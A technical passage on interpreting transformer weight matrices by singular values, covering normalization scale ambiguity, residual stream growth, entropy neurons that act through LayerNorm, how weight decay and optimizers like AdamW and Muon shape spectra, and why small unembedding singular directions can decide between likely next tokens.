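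The same freedom exists at the output of a language model. Multiplying a coordinate's gain in the final normalization by c and dividing the matching column of the unembedding by c leaves the logits unchanged, but it changes the lengths and directions of the tokens' unembedding vectors. These therefore depend partly on how training happened to split the scale between the gain and the matrix. Folding the gain into the matrix removes this ambiguity, and Stolfo et al. and Xu both do this before taking the SVD of the unembedding.

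The folded ranking is better defined but can still be wrong, because normalized coordinates can vary by different amounts. In the diagonal example, folding moves a factor from the input variation into the singular value but doesn't change the damage from deleting either direction. The whitening used in compression avoids this problem. Its singular values depend only on the layer's outputs on real text, so they are the same however training divided the scale between γ and W.

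### Size relative to the residual stream

A pre-norm transformer never divides a layer's output by its own size, only by the size of the residual stream that contains it. If a layer adds a small vector δ to a stream h of length ‖h‖, the direction of the stream changes by

(δ − (δ·ĥ)ĥ)/‖h‖

where ĥ is h divided by its length. (For LayerNorm, this applies after subtracting the mean.) The subtraction appears because the part of δ that lies along h makes the stream longer without turning it, and the next normalization cancels the extra length. Within one matrix, then, two output directions at right angles to the stream keep their relative strength, while one that lies mostly along the stream loses most of its effect. How much this matters varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the alignment between a layer's contribution and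 the stream changes abruptly around the middle of the network.

The stream also tends to get longer. One reason, given in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), is that the sum of L independent random vectors of length 1 has a length of about √L. After 100 such vectors have been added, the stream has a length of about 10, and adding another at right angles turns it by less than six degrees. The stream grows faster when contributions point partly along it. This is natural, according to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), because each layer computes its output from the stream.

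The stream's length grows by very different amounts in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that, over the layers it analysed, the length increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small (11.1% per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (7.7% per layer) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (32.6% per layer). Some architectures limit this growth, for example by scaling down each layer's normalized input according to the layer's depth, so no single correction for depth fits all models.

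Suppose layers 2 and 10 of GPT-2 Small each add a vector of length 5 at right angles to the residual stream. Because the stream grows by 11.1% per layer, it is about 2.3 times longer at layer 10, so the later vector turns the input to the next layers by less than half as much. But the final normalization divides both vectors by the same number, so the early one has no advantage in its direct effect on the logits. Whether equal singular values at different depths have equal effects therefore depends on where later computation uses the output.

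Trained networks partly compensate by producing larger outputs in later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that this increase comes mostly from the learned gains, because regularization keeps the weight matrices small. If so, the raw singular values could look similar at every depth, and the increase would appear only after folding the gains into the matrices.

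The compensation also holds only on average. Normalization removes the length of the stream from a layer's input, so the layer's output cannot adjust to a token whose stream is unusually long or short. This may not matter much for most tokens, because *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that lengths at a given layer vary little. The first token of a text is an exception. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium the length of its stream grows from about 500 to 3,600 in a single early layer and is typically almost ten times that of other tokens' streams. The same output vector therefore has a much smaller relative effect on the first token's stream.

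### Acting through the normalizer

A component of the final hidden state can change the prediction even if the unembedding maps it to zero. Suppose the state has length 10 and gives one token a lead of 3 logits over another. If these are the only plausible tokens, the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. Now add a component of length 10, at right angles to the state, along a direction whose singular value in the unembedding is zero. The state's length becomes √(10² + 10²) = 14.14. Normalization now divides by 14.14 instead of 10, so the lead falls to 3 × 10/14.14 = 2.12 and the first token's probability falls to 0.893.

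The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. The added component has to be large to reduce confidence much. If its length were 1 instead of 10, the lead would fall only from 3 to 2.985.

Deleting the direction from the unembedding matrix would have no effect here, as expected from its singular value. Removing the component from the hidden state before normalization would restore the lead to 3. Removing it but keeping the old divisor would again have no effect. The singular value describes what the unembedding does with the direction but leaves out the direction's effect through the divisor.

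Interpretability researchers often hold the divisor fixed because this makes each component's contribution to the logits a simple product. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They removed each head's output from the final state and recorded the change in the correct token's logit, once with the divisor recomputed and once with it held fixed. Across 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two results differed on average by 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Some of this difference may be a shift shared by all logits, which would not affect the prediction.

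### Entropy neurons

The best-studied components that use this path are entropy neurons. A neuron here is one coordinate of the wide vector inside a feed-forward part, and its output weights are the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence. Earlier researchers noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with large output weights but little apparent influence on any particular token, and suggested that these neurons regulate entropy.

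Stolfo and colleagues searched for such neurons by measuring the length of each neuron's output weights and the cosine similarity between those weights and every token's unembedding vector. If the similarities vary little across the vocabulary, the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts and has little direct effect on the prediction. A few neurons in GPT-2 Small had long output weights and unusually low variance in these similarities. Since weight decay penalizes long weights, Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these neurons had another use.

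To find it, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. They did this once with the final LayerNorm working normally, which gives the total effect, and once with its divisor held at the original value, which gives the direct effect. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

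The SVD of the unembedding explains the small direct effect. GPT-2 Small's unembedding has 768 singular directions, and the singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons' output weights lie almost entirely in the directions with near-zero singular values. Across the layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output weights in these directions also had the largest share of their effect through LayerNorm.

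Fixing the divisor removed around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Training choices may explain some of this variation. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had lower values for the smallest singular values of its unembedding than a version trained without it.

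Stolfo and colleagues studied one neuron in GPT-2 Small on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. They gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repetition. During the repetition, they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first passage. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, and by up to 20% in natural text with repeated six-token phrases. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is confidently right and preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

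The directions these neurons use would come last in a ranking by the unembedding's singular values. Size was still informative for the neurons' output weights, whose large norms were the clue that the neurons mattered. Xu also found that the bottom directions have a direct effect when the normalizer's divisor is held fixed, so they can matter in ways other than through the normalizer.

### Models without LayerNorm

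Removing the normalizer is a more demanding test. Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant, its average over tokens, which makes the operation linear. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also added a penalty to keep the size of the final state similar across tokens.

This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, with a small increase in loss. In GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.764 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.739 for a control model that kept it and had the same amount of fine-tuning. On a second, filtered collection of text, the models without LayerNorm had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that LayerNorm is not essential in these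 models after training. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a related method that phases out normalization during training and merges the resulting fixed map into adjacent matrices.

In GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons had distinctive weights in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. The unembeddings of the control and the model without LayerNorm also had almost identical patterns of near-zero singular values, and the leading entropy neuron aligned with the corresponding directions in almost the same way. Replacing the three neurons' activations with their averages changed the loss in the control but had no measurable effect in the model without LayerNorm. The weights used in an SVD were therefore nearly the same in both models, although the neurons measurably affected the loss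 only in the one whose divisor still changed.

This is strong evidence that these neurons work through the normalizer, although their average effect is modest. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating all three lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. The effect was already weaker in the control, so fine-tuning alone explains part of the neurons' loss of function. Ablating the three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL affected its confidence differently than in the smaller models.

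Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons probably contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

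## How weight decay and the optimizer set the size of a singular value

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep increasing it. This is why Stolfo and colleagues took the large output weights of entropy neurons as a sign that the neurons were useful. The same reasoning does not reliably justify ranking directions by singular value, because decay ties a direction's size to the benefit of making it slightly larger, which can be very different from the damage caused by deleting it.

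### The benefit of a little more size

In its simplest form, weight decay is a penalty added to the loss L, so that training minimizes

L(W) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, and λ sets the strength of the decay. At a stationary point, the gradient of this total is zero, so ∇L = −λW. Multiplying by uᵢᵀ on the left and vᵢ on the right gives

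σᵢ = −uᵢᵀ(∇L)vᵢ/λ

The numerator, −uᵢᵀ(∇L)vᵢ, is the rate at which the loss falls as σᵢ increases. At a stationary point, a singular value therefore equals the direction's marginal benefit divided by λ. The formula does not include the direction's total benefit, which is what deleting the direction would remove.

Suppose a direction of size s lowers the loss by a(1 − e^(−s/c)). Here a is the most the direction can lower the loss, and c determines how large s must be to achieve most of that reduction. Direction A could carry a yes-or-no signal that only has to pass a threshold, while direction B carries a less valuable signal that keeps improving with size.

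| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greatest possible benefit, a | 10 | 1 |
| Size constant, c | 0.1 | 2 |
| Singular value when λ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| Marginal benefit at that size | 0.072 | 0.192 |
| Increase in loss if deleted | 9.99 | 0.62 |
| Singular value when λ = 1 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.1, direction B's singular value is more than twice direction A's, but B is only about one-sixteenth as important. A's contribution to the task is already near its maximum, so slightly increasing its singular value would add little. With λ = 1, A has the larger singular value, although the task is the same.

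The earlier formula for the damage from deleting a term assumed that the loss has no slope at an optimum, but weight decay leaves a slope that adds λσᵢ² to the estimate. Even with this correction, the slope and curvature at the trained sizes give estimates of 0.24 for A and 0.54 for B, which ranks them in the wrong order. Most of A's benefit comes from the first few tenths of its size, too far from its trained value for a local approximation to capture.

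### Training that stops early or uses AdamW

The derivation assumes that training has converged. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) multiplied the same stationarity condition by Wᵀ to obtain a formula for WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. They tested it on networks trained to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The formula matched the weights closely at convergence, but its correlation with them was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. Large language models are often trained on their data only once and stopped before they converge, so the formula is at best approximate for them.

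They also rarely use the simple penalty. Most train with AdamW, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and of its square, v. AdamW moves each weight in proportion to −m/√v and applies decay as a separate step (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*). The two steps cancel when m/√v = −λW for every entry, ignoring a small constant in the denominator.

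Under AdamW, the size of a weight depends on how noisy its gradient is. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of −0.01, but individual gradients have a typical size of 0.1 for the first weight and 1 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the simple penalty gives both weights a size of 0.1, while AdamW gives the first a size of 1 and the second a size of 0.1. AdamW rescales each entry separately, so it can also change the singular directions. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that under some simplifying assumptions AdamW has the same equilibrium points as the simple penalty with a different λ, but notes that the general case is hard to analyse.

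### The equilibrium size of normalized weights

If normalization cancels the overall scale of a matrix W, training with weight decay has no stationary point where W is nonzero. Rescaling W leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to W and cannot equal −λW, as a stationary point would require. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) concluded that the penalty then changes only the scale of the weights, and therefore how far each training step turns them, without making the learned function simpler.

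The size of such weights settles where two effects balance. A step at right angles to a weight vector makes it longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, and decay makes it shorter. With learning rate η, each gradient under AdamW contributes a squared length of about η²C to a vector of C weights, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting these equal gives

‖w‖ ≈ √(ηC/2λ)

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derived this result in *Rotational Equilibrium* by treating training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradients, and found that the predictions held well in real networks. For 4,096 weights, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the length is about 4.5. The formula does not include the loss, so the length does not measure how useful the weights are.

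The formula for the length depends on the optimizer. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradients become smaller as normalized weights grow, and their length is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Making λ sixteen times larger halves the length under SGD but divides it by four under AdamW. In van Laarhoven's small image classifier, the measured lengths resembled the predicted ones at settings where training had time to settle.

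Without weight decay, normalized weights can keep growing. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that this growth reduced the effective learning rate of image classifiers tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. Since the effective learning rate under SGD is inversely proportional to the weights' squared length, their length must have about tripled.

For a whole normalized matrix, this balance sets the sum of the squared singular values but not how that sum is divided among directions. The balance may also affect matrices without a normalizer directly after them. Kosson and colleagues point out that random updates are on average at right angles to the weights even without a normalizer, so part of the size of an AdamW-trained matrix may be accumulated noise.

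### Decay on a product of two matrices

Weight decay acts separately on each factor of attention's query–key and value–output products, and it affects the product differently than it would a single matrix.

The simplest case is a product of two numbers, p = ab. For a given p, the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is smallest when a and b have equal magnitude, where it equals λ|p|. For a product of two matrices, the smallest penalty is λ times the sum of the product's singular values, called the nuclear norm. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that penalizing the factors this way gives the same local minima as penalizing the product's nuclear norm, up to the limit on rank that the factors impose. They also prove that the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during idealized training, long before convergence.

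The nuclear norm pushes small and large singular values down equally, so it can reduce weak ones to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues derive this for a linear network with whitened inputs and a squared-error loss. If the ideal map has a singular value s, the learned value is s/(1 + λ) for a single matrix. For a product of two matrices, it is s − λ, or zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.4, ideal values of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14 in a single matrix, but 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in a product. In both cases, the surviving directions keep their correct order.

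This is not true for every loss. At a minimum of the nuclear-norm problem, every direction with a singular value above zero has the same marginal benefit, λ. In a product of matrices, direction A from the earlier example would settle at 0.69 and direction B at 3.22. Deleting A would still raise the loss by 9.99, and deleting B would raise it by only 0.80. The difference in size is larger than in a single matrix, and ranking by singular value still puts B above A, even though deleting A does more damage.

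Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed experimentally that weight decay lowers the rank of attention products. They trained language models with 125 million parameters and measured the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. This share fell as they increased the decay on the attention matrices, and the common setting of 0.1 already lowered it noticeably. The effect on performance was small. With feed-forward decay at 0.25, perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 with attention decay of 0.1, and 11.58 with 0.25.

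Han and colleagues repeated the measurement on larger models and found that a weight decay of 0.1 left the attention products close to full rank. Increasing it to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product in a one-billion-parameter model but barely changed that of the value–output product. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0, but beyond that both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

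Strong weight decay can worsen a model's loss on held-out text yet improve its performance after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues trained the same model with three decay settings, each time on 140 tokens per parameter. Loss on held-out text was 2.609 with a decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the two models with stronger decay performed noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues suggest lower-rank attention as one possible reason. Stronger decay also changed the models in other ways, so the experiment can't show that the directions lost from attention were unimportant.

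### How the optimizer changes the spectrum

The Muon optimizer shows how much the training method alone can affect singular values. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and computes each update by setting all of that matrix's singular values to about one while keeping its singular directions. A direction with a weak gradient therefore gets about as large an update as one with a strong gradient. If Muon pushes a direction the same way at every step and uses decoupled weight decay with coefficient λ, the direction's singular value approaches 1/λ, up to any fixed rescaling of the updates, however weak the gradient was.

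Researchers summarize the resulting spectra with the stable rank and the effective rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. The effective rank is e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01 and an effective rank of 1.36. If its two singular values were equal, both measures would be 2.

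Muon generally produces flatter spectra than Adam or AdamW. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found this throughout training and across random initializations. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a higher stable rank for query, key and value matrices. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher stable and effective ranks at most layers of three architectures trained on 3D shapes.

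A flatter spectrum does not always mean a better model. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on a small language model and a small image classifier. In the language model, stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon reached a lower validation loss. In the image classifier, AdamW performed better.

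Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) tested which part of Muon's treatment matters in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*. They trained a 12-layer language model on 0.8 billion tokens, applying the treatment to only some directions of each update and leaving the others at their original size.

| Training method | Validation loss |
|---|---:|
| Muon | 3.280 |
| Muon's treatment for all but the few largest update directions | 3.309 |
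| AdamW with a gradual increase in learning rate at the start | 3.396 |
| Muon's treatment for only the largest update directions | 3.425 to 3.875 |

The second method came within 0.03 of Muon's loss, although the directions it amplified held only about 13% of the squared size of the averaged gradient. The small update directions were therefore useful for learning once they were large enough. Shrinking the largest update directions kept the spectrum of the weights flat, but Goyal and Ramkumar concluded that this did not cause the lower loss.

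These experiments change the updates during training but do not delete singular directions from the trained weights. They show that the spread of singular values depends on the optimizer as well as the task, so the same ratio between two singular values may mean different things in a Muon-trained model and an AdamW-trained one. They do not show that the ranking within either model is wrong.

### Balanced layers and linear networks

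Weight decay can also make singular values more meaningful because, among the scalings of two matrices that leave their product unchanged, it favours those that balance the matrices. With vectors written as columns, two adjacent matrices are balanced when W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, which is idealized training with infinitely small steps, weight decay shrinks the difference between the two sides in proportion to e^(−2λt), where λ is the decay strength and t is training time. If the matrices are just the numbers 6 and 0.5 at the start and their product stays at 3, both approach √3, or about 1.73.

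In a balanced pair, each matrix's nonzero singular values are the square roots of the product's. The singular values of a value matrix therefore rank in the same order as those of the value–output product, and the arbitrary choice of G described earlier no longer affects the ranking. The proof for gradient flow does not carry over exactly to AdamW, but Kobayashi and colleagues saw the imbalance disappear under AdamW too, and faster with stronger weight decay. The attention matrices of LLaMA 2 7B were also close to balanced, which fits Kim's finding that public models need little rescaling.

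The consequences of balance are clearest in deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed such networks with whitened inputs and a squared-error loss. They took the SVD of the correlation matrix between inputs and desired outputs. Each term of this SVD is a mode, which consists of an input pattern, the matching output pattern and a strength s. The network's overall map converges to as many of the strongest modes as its narrowest layer allows, with singular values equal to their strengths. Learning a mode takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger modes first.

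Here the ranking by size matches the ranking by importance exactly, because deleting a mode of strength s raises the squared error in proportion to s². In a balanced network with L layers, that mode has a singular value of s^(1/L) in each layer. With four layers, modes of strength 16 and 1 have singular values of 2 and 1. Deleting the first raises the squared error 256 times as much as deleting the second, so the twofold ratio in size greatly understates the difference in importance.

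The exact learning curves that Saxe and colleagues obtained depend on starting weights that keep the modes separate, although small random weights gave very similar curves. Without weight decay, any initial imbalance between layers remains. A simulated nonlinear network learned similarly, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

### The neural feature ansatz

For nonlinear networks, the strongest argument for trusting size comes from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They proposed the neural feature ansatz, which relates a layer's weights to how strongly the network's output responds to changes in the layer's input. For each training example, they take the gradient of the output with respect to that input and multiply it by its own transpose. The average of these products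 is a matrix G, the average gradient outer product. For a direction v of length one, vᵀGv is the average squared response of the output to a small movement along v. The ansatz says that, after training,

WᵀW ∝ G^α

for some positive power α. The singular values of W then rank its input directions by the network's average sensitivity to them. According to *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), G for the first layer also approximates the sensitivity of the true function once a network has learned enough about it.

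The ansatz supports ranking directions by singular value. The response along vᵢ is σᵢ²Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the average squared response of the output to movement along uᵢ. With α = ½, the power that later work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed, σᵢ² is proportional to σᵢ√Dᵢ, so σᵢ² is proportional to Dᵢ. For a well-fitted network with a squared-error loss, Dᵢ is approximately the downstream sensitivity in the formula for deleting a term. Large singular values would then go with high downstream sensitivity, and the estimated damage from deletion would be proportional to σᵢ⁴ times the input variation along vᵢ. A direction with twice the singular value of another would be less important only if the input varied less than a sixteenth as much along it.

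The evidence for the ansatz is broad. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks and found median correlations above 0.85 between WᵀW and G. They also tested a network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. Both matrices highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, almost to chance. This test changed image regions, not individual singular directions, but it shows that the matrices had identified something the network relied on.

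The match also depends on the initial weights. For the 121 tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues initialized the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. The ansatz therefore describes the change in the weights during training. It need not describe the full matrix in a network that stays close to its random initialization, such as the one in which Staats and colleagues found that small singular values mattered.

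Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the relation for the first layer of linear networks with L layers, where α = 1/L. It holds throughout training if the layers start balanced, and eventually if weight decay balances them. They also found that it fails for a nonlinear network that adds ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. The first-layer weights form the identity matrix, so every direction has a singular value of 1. But the average squared response is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), because when both inputs are positive, their effects add along (1, 1) and cancel along (1, −1).

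Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which training gives larger weights to a feature that matters less on average. The network learns the function 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly all inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and one in 100,000 is drawn at random from vectors whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. The network is most sensitive on average to x₁ and x₂, but the x₃x₄ term takes larger weights to produce because its coefficient is much larger. After a million training steps with weight decay, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and G was below 0.068, while the similarity between WᵀW and the formula from the stationarity condition was 0.994.

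Removing x₁x₂ from the target function would raise the average squared error over all inputs by about 0.0004, while removing x₃x₄ would raise it by about 0.00003. By this measure, x₃x₄ is about 14 times less important, even though it has the larger weights. On the rare random inputs alone, removing x₃x₄ would raise the error by about 2.8 and removing x₁x₂ by only about 0.001.

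## The output layer: small singular values that decide between likely tokens

The unembedding is a good place to test the ranking by singular value, because only the softmax follows it, so no later layer can amplify or compensate for a change in its output. In the formula for the damage from deleting an SVD term, the downstream sensitivity is usually hard to estimate, but here it depends only on the model's next-token probabilities. Xu used this to test whether the directions that move the logits least also matter least for the prediction.

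### What the softmax ignores

The softmax gives token t the probability

pₜ = e^(ℓₜ) / Σₛ e^(ℓₛ)

where ℓₜ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by e^c, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same.

In Xu's example, a model has to continue "She poured the milk into the", and both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Suppose their logits are 12.0 and 11.9. If no other token is plausible, "cup" has a probability of 52.5%. Adding 100 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens moves the logit vector by a distance of about 22,400 without changing any probabilities, whereas adding 0.2 to the logit of "glass" alone moves the vector by only 0.2 but makes "glass" more likely than "cup".

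A direction that raised every logit equally could therefore have the largest singular value in the unembedding and no effect on the prediction. Like Stolfo and colleagues, Xu subtracts the part shared by all logits before computing the SVD. But no such correction removes the less extreme cases, in which most of the length of the logit change comes from tokens that have almost no chance of coming next.

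### Two measures of the same change

The squared logit distance is D = ‖δℓ‖², where δℓ is the change in the logits minus its average over the V tokens. Moving the unembedding's input by one unit along vᵢ gives D = σᵢ², so the singular values measure logit distance.

The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities measures the effect on the prediction. For small changes, it is approximately the Fisher term, F = ½Varₚ(δℓ), where Varₚ is the variance across tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

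To compare D and F, we can write both as sums over pairs of tokens. For any weights q that add up to one, the weighted variance equals the sum of qₛqₜ(δℓₛ − δℓₜ)² over all pairs. Equal weights of 1/V give a variance of D/V, and the model's probabilities give 2F. Therefore

D = (1/V) Σ (δℓₛ − δℓₜ)²

2F = Σ pₛpₜ(δℓₛ − δℓₜ)²

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, nearly all of which include an implausible token. D weights every pair equally, while F weights each pair by the product of its two tokens' probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens contribute much to F.

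Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of about one half, while 10,000 other tokens share a total probability of 0.1%.

| Change in the logits | D | F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise "cup" by 1 and lower "glass" by 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raise each of the 10,000 unlikely tokens by 1 | 8,000 | 0.0005 |

The second change has a squared distance 4,000 times larger and a Fisher term 1,000 times smaller.

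For a single singular direction, the comparison takes a simple form. A change along vᵢ moves the logits along the output direction uᵢ, and both D and F are proportional to σᵢ², so

F/D = ½Varₚ(uᵢ)

The singular value cancels. It is small when the tokens' unembedding vectors differ little along vᵢ on average over the whole vocabulary. The few tokens that are plausible in a given context may still differ considerably along vᵢ, but this has to be tested empirically.

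### Changes of equal length

Xu tested ten language models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu used 512 of the documents for calibration and measured the effects on the other 1,024.

Xu sorted the unembedding's singular directions by singular value into twenty bands of equal size. The bottom band contains the 5% with the smallest singular values, or 205 directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For each document, Xu replaced the final hidden state's component in one band with its average over the calibration documents. As a control, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces of the same dimension, rescaling each change to match the length of the band's change. Xu held the normalizer's divisor fixed, which ruled out effects through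 the mechanism that entropy neurons use.

The bottom band's changes moved the logits less than the random changes did, with a squared distance 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. Yet in every model, their average effect on the prediction, measured by KL divergence, and the average increase in loss were both several times as large. The bottom band's changes altered which token was most probable in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. They also lowered next-token accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points, while the random changes lowered it by at most 4.

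The singular values in the bottom band were small but mostly not close to zero, so these directions are not a null space like the one Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. The mean squared singular value in the band was 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, and there was no gap at the band's edge. The two Qwen models had a few directions with singular values near zero, which accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the bottom band's change but contributed almost nothing to its effect. When Xu left them out, the effect on the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes in one model and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in the other. A singular value near zero was therefore a reliable sign that a direction had little direct effect, but a merely small one was not.

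The effect of changing the bottom band varied widely between documents. Per unit of squared logit distance, it was larger than the effect of random changes in 83 to 93% of documents. The total effect was larger in only 47 to 68%, because changing the band moves the logits much less. For the median document, the extra loss compared with random changes was close to zero, between −0.13 and 0.02 nats. (A rise of one nat means that the correct token's probability has fallen to about 37% of its former value.) The tenth of documents with the largest extra loss accounted for 63 to 115% of the total. A share above 100% is possible because, across the other documents combined, changing the bottom band increased the loss less than random changes did.

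Xu then computed F/D for all twenty bands, again relative to random changes, and called the result the consequence spectrum. Over most bands it stays within about a factor of two of the random value. It rises steeply over the last few bands and is highest in the bottom band in all ten models. Xu repeated the measurement with shorter texts, computer code and two instruction-tuned models. The bottom band had the highest value in all 56 combinations in total. The comparison at equal length held in all but one, the eighth token of code in Qwen3-8B.

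Letting the normalizer's divisor vary as usual made little difference. The bottom band's effect relative to random changes was 1.00 to 1.21 times its value with the divisor fixed.

### Which tokens the bottom directions separate

If the pair formula explains the result, the unembedding vectors of the two leading candidates should differ more along the bottom directions than those of other token pairs do. For each document, Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens and measured what share of its squared length lay in each band. A random direction would have 5% of its squared length in the bottom band on average. For two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the expected share is about 2%, because the band's singular values are small. For the two leading candidates, the share was several times 5%, for example 18 to 28% at earlier positions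 in web text.

Most of this is a property of common tokens in general. When Xu drew pairs of tokens in proportion to how often the models predict them, the share was 7.2 to 10.8 times that of uniformly drawn pairs. The share for the leading pair was 1.29 to 1.59 times higher than for these frequently predicted pairs. Spelling variants don't explain it, since only 126 of 10,240 leading pairs differed just in capitalization, a leading space or an ending.

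The bottom band caused extra loss only in the groups of documents where it contained more than 5% of the difference between the leading tokens. Across individual documents, this share had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.82 with the band's effect on the prediction.

The "cup" and "glass" example describes only part of this effect, because the bottom band affects whether the two leading tokens remain in the lead as well as the choice between them. Xu divided the band's extra effect on the prediction into three parts. Shifts of probability between the leading pair and all other tokens made up 44 to 64%, shifts within the pair 27 to 51%, and shifts among the remaining tokens 1 to 15%. In eight of the ten models, when the bottom band's change replaced the top token, the runner-up took its place less often than under random changes.

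Xu tested that choice more directly by replacing the bottom-band component in one document with that of a donor document whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In nine models, this closed the gap between the two documents in the log-odds of these tokens by a median of 15 to 54% more than random replacements did. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 13%, with an interval that included zero. Donors chosen at random produced no measurable shift toward the donor's preference between the two tokens, but a random donor typically gives both of them a negligible probability.

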